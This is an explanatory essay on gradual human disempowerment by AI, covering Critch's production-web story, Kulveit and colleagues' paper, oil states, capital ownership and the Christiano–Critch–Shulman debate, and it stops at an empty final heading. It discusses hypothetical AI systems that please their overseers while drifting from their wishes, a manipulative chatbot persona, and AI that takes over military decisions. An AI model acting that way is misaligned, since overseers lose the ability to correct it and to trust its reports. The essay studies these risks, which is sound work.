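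Sahoo (2026) tries to model such losses in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to chase visible crises and neglect slower dangers. In Sahoo's account, crises take money and experts away from long-term work. The weakened institutions delegate more decisions to AI, and this weakens them further. Let *C* be an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend. It changes from one year to the next according to

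*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*u*ₜ),

where *D* is the share of decisions the institution delegates, and *u* is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and of skills that people stop practising. An institution that delegated everything and never used its capacity would lose 17% of it a year, and have about 6% left after 15 years.

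Sahoo reports that after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as formal channels for challenging decisions, capacity falls too low for institutions to recover. With slower erosion, this takes 40 to 50 years. Capacity reaches that point under every set of rates, which Sahoo takes as evidence that the result is robust.

But the equation guarantees this result because it has no term for recovery. Capacity can never rise, even if the institution takes back every decision and trains new staff. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, an institution that delegated everything would settle at about 23% of its original capacity instead of sinking towards zero, and it could recover fully if it stopped delegating. We would want such a model to help us work out whether people can retrain fast enough.

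Sahoo's historical check doesn't settle the matter either. It puts American federal spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and $92 billion in 2024, or about 86% and 52% of the federal budget. But the whole budget in 2007 was over $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. The useful part of the paper is the idea that lost capacity and further delegation reinforce each other, which is plausible without the numbers.

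Dependence grows even where people keep their skills. Hila draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that once enough people use an inferior technology, others can do better by choosing it over a superior one. For example, a supermarket chain might want to return to human buyers, but only if its suppliers had human sales staff for them to talk to. The suppliers might be willing to hire sales staff, but only if the supermarkets had human buyers, so both keep their software. They could solve this problem by agreeing to switch together, since neither would gain by breaking the agreement, whereas each of the ten boards would gain by breaking theirs.

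Each actor can also stop only its own part in the process. If one of the ten boards restored its check-ins after all ten had dropped them, it would fall from 93 to 86.5 and remove only a tenth of the harm. A government can close the automated factories in its own territory, but if the country imports its medicine from automated factories abroad, it still depends on those factories and has less to trade for the medicine.

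### Are real companies that efficient?

Critch's story assumes that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. A reader who admired the story objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may reject changes they dislike. Regulators can also require companies to use human workers. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for more than 70 years, and petrol stations there survived because drivers mostly fill up near home.

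*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects many slower examples from history. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although it needed no new science. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanical sawmills because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. England did not collapse, even though the Dutch were sawing timber with windmills during that time.

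This slack offers less protection the larger the advantage that companies forgo. Take two companies of equal size, one with human managers that grows by 9% a year and an automated one that grows by 10%. The automated company needs about 76 years to become twice as large as the other, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider. If it grows by 30% a year, it needs about four years. The objection is therefore strong while AI gives companies a modest advantage, but much weaker if human check-ins come to take up most of a project's time.

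Competition between countries may also be weaker than version 1c implies. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that countries which flout international rules rarely attract innovation, because innovation also needs educated people, capital and the rule of law. But the essay adds that a technology is much easier for other countries to copy once it exists. The lenient countries in Critch's story only have to host companies that already know what to do.

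Shipping shows both tendencies. Shipowners register much of the world's fleet in a few countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules and higher taxes at home. But ports inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones. A country with a large market could similarly refuse goods from companies without human check-ins, if it could do without the goods.

### When have people held back?

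Governments and scientists have given up promising technologies more often than many people realise. Maas reports that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust", and nobody built the bomb Edward Teller designed to be 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though many need further study, and some of the technologies may not have worked well enough.

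People have also resisted technologies with large economic benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has held back even small experiments. Safety rules have made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

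These cases are less reassuring than the sums suggest, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives but might have earned little extra. AI Impacts gives this as the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

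Several attempts at restraint have failed. In 1899 European powers agreed at The Hague not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas at Loos that September. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Efforts to limit greenhouse gases have not stopped yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels from rising by more than 60% since 1990.

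Japan's experience supports both sides. Maas counts the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year restraint on firearms among his examples. The restraint lasted while the shoguns had no serious rival at home and kept most foreigners out. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the domains that opposed it hurried to buy modern guns, as one would expect from Critch's control loop once competition returned.

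Maas himself doubts that AI will be an easy case. In the past, restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it made any money, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. But AI has many developers, and they can make money from it at every stage. AI Impacts adds that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one updating a search engine. Current proposals to slow AI down face the same difficulties.

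The most hopeful comparison is with nuclear war. One reply to Critch's story points out that the great powers have so far avoided destroying one another, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. A few governments control most of the world economy, so few would need to sign an agreement. Intent-aligned AI systems might even warn them in time and help them negotiate.

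The game helps to explain why nuclear war is easier to avoid than climate change. A leader who starts a nuclear war is likely to die in it or lose his country, so he would lose more than he could gain. A country that burns coal bears only a small part of the damage, and much of that damage comes decades later. In its early years, the production web is more like climate change, with immediate benefits and a disputed future danger. Once it visibly threatens everyone's life, it is more like nuclear war, and governments would have strong reason to act together. Critch's argument therefore holds only if the danger stays disputed until people can no longer do without the companies.

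If automated companies caused mass deaths while people could still run the economy without them, governments might impose strict limits that lasted for generations. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and that opponents of risky medical trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated for decades. In Critch's fastest version of the story, governments have no such disaster to warn them, and they respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the automated companies are giving people free houses.

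## Would economies and states still serve people whose work they no longer need?

In Critch's story, the automated companies retire their workers on generous terms and keep selling everyone cheap goods for years. But a company without workers has less reason to care whether people are healthy, and a government that collects its taxes from machines has less reason to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could end that need.

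Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep institutions serving them. People do it explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because no economy, state or culture has ever run without human work and thought, so one that ruins its people damages itself. For example, a mining company may open a clinic in a remote town only because sick miners dig less coal. If machines replace the miners, the company loses that reason, and the town must find another way to get a doctor. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit support because no society has yet had to do without it.

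AI would also weaken explicit means of influence, such as strikes and boycotts. A strike does little harm to an employer who can quickly replace the strikers with AI, and a boycott matters less when human customers account for a small part of a company's sales.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as evidence of a system in which people mostly produce things for other people. In their example, farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all help supply a customer with coffee. They work mainly for their own benefit and don't need to care about her, and she can pay for the coffee because somebody needs her work too.

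Much of the 40% of income that isn't paid for work also goes to people, as owners of companies, land and houses. If machines took over all work, the workers' share would fall to zero, but humanity as a whole would lose its income only if the owners lost theirs too. The economic argument therefore depends on who would own the machines.

Earlier machines left people with other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make those decisions too, which would leave displaced workers without more demanding jobs to move into. Employers using AI would also avoid the costs of minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which apply however able a worker is. And people may stop preparing for a job before machines can do it. If hospitals expect software to read all their scans in ten years, few young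 doctors will train as radiologists, and the hospitals will then need the software even if it isn't good enough.

Wages might give little warning that human work is about to lose its value. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks. They rise because the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck in production, so employers pay well for them. Wages then collapse late in the process, but before machines have taken over every task.

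### The state

A government that taxes wages collects more when its people are healthy, educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments educated their citizens to grow their economies, and about two generations later both countries were democracies. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would have more reason to look after data centres than schools.

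In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with almost all of the paper but doubts that taxes matter so much. In 2012 the presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax, yet those people could vote like everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks it matters more that people can rebel or not be there to do the work.

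The need for human soldiers and police restrains governments more directly. A government can't do too much harm to the groups it recruits from, and its forces can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An automated unit would have stormed it unless somebody had designed it to refuse. Surveillance software might also find the organisers of a protest before it began.

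Human officials and judges also soften the law when they decide how to apply it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the rules might become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to tell them what they were allowed to do.

Being needed can't be the only reason states serve people, though. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of most rich countries. Pensioners vote, and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Planters in the American South needed the labour of the people they enslaved and treated them with great cruelty. That need gave planters a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to give them rights.

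Kulveit and colleagues write that human involvement creates most of the alignment between states and the people they govern. These cases suggest a weaker claim, that a state's dependence on its people limits how badly it can treat them before it harms itself. The case of pensioners is encouraging, but they live among working people who can strike, enlist and pay taxes on their behalf, and no state has yet had a population made up entirely of pensioners.

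### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand followers in nineteenth-century America and has almost none today. An idea that harms its followers can last a long time, but one that harms them badly enough tends to disappear with them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken once AI systems write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, because a destructive idea could then spread without living followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes sceptical of other parts of their paper, calls this a great point.

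"Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, is an early example of a pattern of behaviour passing from one AI system to another through public text. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the pattern still depended on people, who did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

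### When one repair strains another

A natural objection is that economies and states keep each other in check. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden of supporting people to the state just when the state needs its citizens less.

A journalist who used to live on her salary might come to depend on a monthly government payment. While she earned a salary, her employer could dismiss her, but she could look for another, and the state would have lost tax revenue if enough people like her had emigrated. Once she depends on the payment, the state saves money if she leaves, so she loses that influence over it. The state also gains influence over her, because an official who dislikes her articles can find a fault in her paperwork and suspend the payment instead of arresting her.

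Other fixes have similar side effects. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct power over the state, anyone who can sway voters also gains power over the state. Harmful influence can spread from one system to another as easily as helpful influence. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

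The danger of this shift depends on how a country designs its payments. Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. An official can't easily withhold it from one critic, because the same rule covers everyone. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote him out, and he withdrew from his campaign for re-election two years later. So a universal payment protects individuals fairly well, but its size still depends on the people's power over their government.

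### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive all 100. Some decades later it produces 1,000 units, of which people receive 200. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%, and most companies now earn money by supplying machines rather than people. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does.

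Losing control could look like success in politics and culture as well. Crime might fall and public services improve while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was. The paper compares humanity's possible cultural future to the present position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and distant communities keep in closer touch, but these peoples have little influence on the larger societies around them.

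In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, though the economy may be enormous. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop providing goods that only people use. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people with limitless entertainment in virtual worlds who struggle to afford necessities. The state might treat human decisions as a security risk and remove people from its procedures, leaving citizens to live under rules they couldn't understand.

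The first condition doesn't automatically lead to the second. In the example above, people who are twice as rich can buy twice as much of anything that factories can make more of at the same cost. Their falling share hurts them when they compete for something in limited supply, such as farmland, or when those with the larger share use it to change the laws. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. They say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead" to extinction.

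### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside the ordinary economy, usually from oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for governments funded by AI profits. If they are right, oil money should make governments less answerable to their people.

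Many studies found that dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that these studies mostly compared countries with one another. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing.

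Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They first plotted resource income against democracy for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight countries and increase in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They then ran statistical tests on 163 countries, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide trends. They found no sign that oil harmed democracy, and their main estimate was a slightly positive effect.

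Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion about recent decades. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few large international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded better contracts. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Before this change, most rulers had little oil money to rely on, so an analysis of all 175 years of data could miss an effect that appeared in the last 30.

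Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the graphs of 53 countries had no control group. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized much faster. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers.

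Their estimates of the effect depend heavily on when they assume it changed. On a scale from 0 for full autocracy to 100 for full democracy, an extra $2,618 of yearly oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point if the effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Even at its strongest, oil accounts for only 0.34% of the variation in scores within countries between 1945 and 2006, and about 4.5% among authoritarian producers after the mid-1980s, so most of what makes a country more or less democratic must be something else.

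Studies with other designs also tend to find that oil harms democracy. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 points below its trend after three decades, although the estimates were less precise when he measured oil per person. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic, so that count alone proves little, but after 15 years the countries' relative scores had also risen by an average of 9 points.

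Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a clear negative link between oil and democracy, which varied considerably between regions and institutions. Some economists who use other methods still find no lasting effect. On balance, the evidence suggests that large oil revenues have helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s.

There is much less reason to expect oil revenues to destroy democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that had none. Most of the 12 became less democratic than their comparisons in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross note other studies that found oil had no average effect on democracies. Norway's democratic institutions were well established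 when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and they have survived. If AI profits work like oil money, established democracies might keep their elections through the change.

But in the paper's argument, states depend on their people in more than one way, and oil money replaces only their taxes. Norway taxes its citizens less than it otherwise would, but it still needs them as nurses, soldiers and engineers. Even an oil-rich dictator has to keep his generals loyal and prevent unrest in his capital. Andersen and Ross describe the usual theory, in which rulers spend oil money on lower taxes and on favours for supporters. Such spending makes sense only while those supporters could turn against them, and a ruler with automated police would have less need to buy anyone's loyalty. We therefore can't learn from oil states what happens when a government no longer needs its people for anything.

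Democracy scores also don't measure whether people live well. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no political voice, while Qatari citizens receive free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs. Qatar thus treats the workers it needs most worse than the citizens it could most easily do without. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich while much of the population stayed poor. In these two countries, how well people live seems to depend more on citizenship and the ruler's choices than on whose work the economy needs. So people could live well without being needed, but their welfare would depend on those who held power.

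### Won't people own the machines?

Retired shareholders live on dividends without anyone needing their work, and perhaps all of humanity could do the same. If machines did all the work, all income would go to the owners of machines, land and patents. Owners who reinvested most of their income could keep their wealth growing as fast as the economy indefinitely. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that full automation would steeply increase inequality among people unless governments taxed capital. On this view, people would still own the economy, and the danger is that a few of them would own nearly all of it.

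Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies with the history of the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning families held most of the wealth and also controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, so these families seemed best placed to profit from it. But within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had become minor or irrelevant, even in countries where no revolution had dispossessed it.

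Part of the reason was that wealth shifted from land to factories. Land gave a modest, predictable return, while factories were riskier but could grow much faster. Landowners might have protected themselves by buying a small share of every new business, but Millidge thinks this is harder than it sounds, because most growth in a technological revolution comes from new companies. Index funds today hold companies that are already large, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Some of the most successful companies also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares.

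The landowners also couldn't tell what their land was worth to an industrialist. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus. Suppose a farmer would earn £50 a year from the field after costs, so the rent is just under £50. A mill on the same field would earn £1,000, but the landlord knows nothing about mills, and his neighbours also have fields to let, so he asks for £60. The mill owner keeps £940 and builds another mill. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up wealth of their own from surpluses that owners fail to capture in this way, even if people start out owning everything.

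He argues that owners who capture anything less than 100% of new wealth must see their share shrink towards zero. This is right in the long run, but the speed depends on how much leaks away. Suppose people begin with all the capital, the economy doubles again and again, and people keep a fraction *c* of the growth that their own capital produces. After *n* doublings, their share of all wealth is

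((1 + *c*)/2)ⁿ.

If people keep 99% of the growth on what they own each time the economy doubles, they still own about 95% of it after ten doublings, when it is roughly a thousand times its original size. If they keep 50%, they own less than 6%, though they are still 58 times as rich as when they started. Millidge thinks established owners today probably receive less than half of new value, which is close to the second case. He also expects most people to live better during this period than they do now, even as their influence declines.

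However, the mill owner was a person who could own property, sign contracts and later stand for Parliament, whereas the law today doesn't let an AI system own anything. If wealth moves from old shareholders to human founders, humanity's share stays the same. For humanity as a whole to fall behind, AI systems must be able to keep what they earn, either because the law changes or because nobody enforces it. Mowshowitz expects many people to set up AI systems as independent agents on purpose. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to do this, and thinks regulation could prevent it for some time.

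In comments on the forum LessWrong, readers disputed both the history and the forecast in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. A third thought that people would keep most of their capital if their AI systems were both competitive and truly loyal, arguing that the aristocrats would have done far better if the industrialists they financed had wanted only to make them richer. Another reader doubted Millidge's view of incentives, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't, and that the same is probably true of software.

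Millidge's last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Scattered shareholders already have little control over managers, as Berle and Means described, and Millidge expects them to have even less over AI managers that are faster and better informed. He thinks the practical point of no return may come long before people lose majority ownership. The battery company's directors are already past that point, although shareholders still own the whole company and collect their dividends.

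So the ownership argument explains fairly well how people could keep an income, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to keep influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, made a similar point in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads with very little room to act. The British royal family is still wealthy, but Parliament could change the laws it lives under, and the family's wealth gives it no way to prevent that.

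Owning the machines also wouldn't help people who own nothing. The poorer half of American households has about 2.5% of the country's private wealth. If wages disappeared, most of these households would live on payments from the state, so their income would depend on who controls the government rather than on who owns the machines. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks growing welfare states would pass on some of the surplus. That is possible, but it requires governments to keep answering to voters.

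### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the 2025 paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Cowen points out that no reliable process has ever guided the development of cultures. Governments could at least change course in an emergency, as the pandemic closures of 2020 show.

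Cowen adds that individuals have always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but most people are safe because societies rarely unite like this. The rich don't all collude with one another, and AI systems in China and the United States seem unlikely to collude either. He therefore expects AI systems to keep checking and balancing one another, and sees no real argument in the paper that enough of them would combine against people.

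Mowshowitz replies that the paper doesn't assume collusion. He accepts that nobody was ever in charge of everything, but argues that human preferences still shaped events because the bakers, soldiers and office workers were all human and wanted things for themselves. When an institution failed them badly enough, it broke down or they replaced it. If AI systems did all this work, an institution could fail people completely and keep running. The paper's argument depends only on this difference between the past and the future, so it can hold even if humanity never steered the past.

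Cowen and Mowshowitz also disagree about whom competition protects. Cowen is right that competition can save a weak person from exploitation. If two employers want the same cook, neither can treat her very badly, but that is because both want something she has. Mowshowitz compares people's future position to that of monkeys. Human governments and companies have checked one another for centuries, but this has done nothing to protect monkeys' forests, and the monkeys that survive do so partly because some people want them to.

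The comparison goes too far if people still own the competing AI systems, or if those systems want what their owners want, because monkeys have no lawyers working to protect their forest. Mowshowitz thinks even loyal systems wouldn't be enough, because competition would push their owners to stop supervising them, just as it pushed the ten boards to drop their check-ins. Cowen's checks and balances could still protect people then, as long as some of the competing systems kept trying to protect them after people stopped giving orders.

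## Would AI systems that faithfully serve their users prevent this?

Cowen's checks and balances would work best if every person, company and government had an AI system that tried to do what they wanted. In the comments on his 2021 post about the production web, Critch argued about this case with Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. Critch thought humanity could die out even if each company's software served its owners fairly well. Christiano and Shulman thought this very unlikely, because software that served its owners would not let them die.

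### Why would a loyal chief executive let its shareholders die?

Christiano accepted most of the automation in Critch's story, agreeing that competition would push companies to automate fully, produce efficiently and reinvest much of what they earned. But a company whose software was loyal to its shareholders would do all of this too, and would then have enormous wealth to spend on them. So competition doesn't explain why the shareholders in Critch's story never receive anything.

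He then questioned the end of the story, when farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run out while the machines go on building factories. He argued that if the program running a company serves its shareholders and they are short of food, it should work as hard at getting food as at getting electricity. It should also have told the board much earlier where things were heading. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued that the story describes ordinary misalignment, because its software doesn't serve the companies' owners.

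Critch answered with the example of the board that drops its check-ins. The software is only doing what its directors told it to do, so he considers this a failure of bargaining between the boards.

Christiano replied that software is misaligned if it keeps a board content while drifting further from what the board wants. Someone who takes your belongings and won't return them isn't serving you, even if you could have stopped him by checking on him every day. Someone who behaves well only while you can check, knowing that the rest of what he does will kill you, isn't serving you either.

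This is a good reply to Critch's original version of the story. A family that tells its lawyer to run the estate without asking for approval still expects him to call before he sells the house. Loyal AI systems could likewise sign ten thousand supply contracts a day without consulting anyone, but still check with people before making a decision that affects their drinking water.

A different example supports Critch's argument better. Suppose a thousand companies pump equal amounts of water from the same underground reservoir. Each company's AI system tells its board, correctly, that pumping less would bankrupt the company and save almost no water. The boards follow this honest advice, and the reservoir runs dry. Christiano agreed that aligned systems don't automatically bargain well, so he could accept this example. But he would ask why a thousand AI systems that all predict the shortage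 don't negotiate a limit, or advise their owners to ask the government for one.

### Is 99.99% aligned good enough?

Critch complained that Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to think of it as a number, and warned against rounding up numbers close to 1. However many times you multiply 1 by itself, you get 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is zero for all practical purposes.

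The arithmetic is right, but Critch didn't specify what the 0.9999 measures. It could be the chance that a single decision contains no fatal error. In that case, we can multiply the probabilities if the decisions are independent and one error is enough to ruin everything. Most decisions don't meet these conditions. For example, a purchasing program that gets one order in 10,000 wrong will make about 100 mistakes in a million orders, and the company will return the goods.

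Decisions by copies of the same program aren't independent either. Suppose a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe. Running a million copies leaves that chance at 1 in 10,000, because either every copy has the flaw or none does. Multiplying the probabilities as if the copies were independent would wrongly make catastrophe almost certain.

The number could also be the share of people's wishes that survives each time a system trains its successor, hands on a task or loses a safeguard. This fits Critch's argument better, since he describes a gradual loss that every board approves. About 99% is left after 100 steps, about 90% after 1,000, and only 37% after 10,000. Multiplying is justified here if the losses all go in the same direction and nobody reverses them, as when someone photocopies a photocopy.

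Now suppose that after every *k* steps, people compare the system with what they originally wanted and repair it completely. The share then never falls below 0.9999ᵏ, however many steps follow. With a repair every 100 steps, that minimum is about 99%. The million in Critch's exponent therefore applies only if nobody corrects anything for a million steps, so his point about check-ins is more important than his arithmetic.

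A board has to compare each year's software with what it originally wanted. If it compares the software only with the previous year's and tolerates a 1% loss each time, it will have lost half of what it wanted after about 70 years without ever seeing an alarming result.

Repairs also require somebody to notice the errors. If a million important decisions contain 100 potentially fatal errors on average, and a team of reviewers catches 99% of them, one gets through on average, and the chance that none does is about 37%. A second team that also catches 99%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, raises that chance to 99%. But if the second team relies on the same software as the first and overlooks the same errors, the chance stays at 37%.

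### Would advisers warn governments in time?

Shulman was more interested in governments than in boards. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. That was more than half of the world total, which was below $100 trillion. Shulman gave the total as over $130 trillion, but that figure is adjusted for local prices and the country figures are not. These countries had an even larger share of the AI and computing industries.

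Suppose intent alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie about a coming extermination. Highly capable advisers would then warn the leaders of these countries that unregulated competition was going to kill them and everyone else. These few leaders could strike a bargain and impose it on companies and smaller countries. They could give up a lot of output and still stay ahead of everyone else. In the reservoir example, the government's own advisers would give it the same forecast, and it would limit the pumping. As an exception, Shulman allowed that AI might enable tiny firms or countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

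Kosoy added that people could ask loyal systems to design better ways for AI systems to cooperate. A system would also have reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same.

Critch doubted that anything would prompt the leaders to meet. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one country, a group that cares more about efficient business than about those values grows so gradually that it alarms neither country's leaders. The group makes its country more productive. By the time the other country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and the second country lets a similar group grow to keep up. The AI systems in this example do what their users want, but those users no longer care about preserving humanity.

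Christiano asked why such a group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also run efficient companies and reinvest the profits. He thought looking after people would cost far too little to decide who wins. Critch replied that anyone who wanted influence would find it easiest to copy the efficient group or invest in it, and that people who share one simple goal cooperate unusually well.

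Christiano tested this with an example about widget makers in the United States and China. To overwhelm both countries, the two industries would have to cooperate better than the two governments do. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, and one that sold them at a good price would be doing what the United States wanted. Critch answered that automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when this benefited both. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the deal would harm their countries. Critch never gave the concrete example Christiano asked for, so his account of how the efficient group wins is incomplete.

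Shulman's argument also has a gap. Leaders will act on a warning that they are about to die, but they might not act if an honest adviser can only report a 3% chance of disaster within 40 years and adds that slowing down would let a rival pull ahead. Shulman conceded that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

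### Honest advisers who are wrong

A loyal AI system can still give terrible advice. Another commenter described a hypothetical war between two governments whose AI systems are honest and mean well. The systems are poor at military strategy, but the leaders believe they are superb at it and hand over most military decisions. The systems commit their countries to instant retaliation against certain threats, tell the leaders about these commitments, and sincerely assure them that this is the safest policy. One side's commitment then triggers the other's. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that taking back command mid-war would be even more dangerous, and the war continues until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

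Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. If AI were capable enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it would also be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining might still fail and destroy both sides, but the systems should be able to tell their leaders beforehand how likely this was.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see the systems outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume they would do the same in war, and fear of falling behind might discourage further tests. Governments have trusted overconfident military staffs before. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping Britain would stay neutral, wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia instead of attacking France. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment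 of a million men. A general who had run the army's railway section later argued that the army could have done it.

Shulman's answer depends on whether AI systems that are good at fighting wars are also good at forecasting them. An AI system could practise tactics in millions of simulated battles, but nobody could score its forecasts of nuclear war between automated armies, because there has never been one. It might be excellent at tactics but badly overconfident about the danger of such a war, and the leaders using it would have seen only its tactical skill. The commenter thought leaders could judge their systems well only if researchers had already studied how AI systems behave in conflicts, which is much of the work Critch was calling for.

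### Does the disaster need two failures?

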